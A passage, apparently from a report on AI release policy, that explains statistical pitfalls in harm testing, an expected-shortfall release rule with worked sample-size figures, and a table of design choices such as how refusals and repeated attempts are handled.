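Testing many versions of a model creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions that are all slightly above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The correction for multiple system prompts also applies here.

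### What a release rule would have to specify

The rule "expected shortfall must not exceed 5" needs more detail before it can be used. A more complete version would be "With 95% confidence, the worst 0.1% of replies to a random sample of real conversations must have an average harm score of at most 5 out of 100."

Under this rule, a model with no harmful replies in its sample passes only if the sample has at least 60,000 replies, because the bound at that size is 3 × 100/(60,000 × 0.001) = 5. Model C, which scores 100 on one reply in 10,000, has a true expected shortfall of 10 and should fail. The chance that it produces no harmful replies in a sample of 60,000 is about 0.25%.

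The rule still leaves several choices open, and each can change the outcome.

| Choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source of the conversations | Ordinary use may contain few attacks, while a set of attacks does not show how common failures are |
| Harm scale and judge | A low maximum score understates catastrophes, and false alarms can fill the tail |
| Treatment of refusals | If refusals score 0, a useless model passes |
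| Unit of measurement | Single replies do not reveal failures that all happen on the same day |
| Limit on the mean | Without one, harm outside the tail can grow |
| Number of attempts | Repeated testing lets unsafe versions pass by luck |
| Changes after the test | A new system prompt or filter changes the harm distribution |

Financial regulators already base requirements on expected shortfall. The methods for filtering outputs, choosing prompts and training models come from research papers that tested them on openly available models. Those tests are not evidence that AI developers use the methods to decide whether to release a model.

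AILuminate scores responses pass or fail, so its 0.1% limit on violations for the top grade is equivalent to an expected shortfall of at most 0.02 at t = 0.05. Switching to expected shortfall would make the rule reflect severity only if the benchmark also graded violations by severity.
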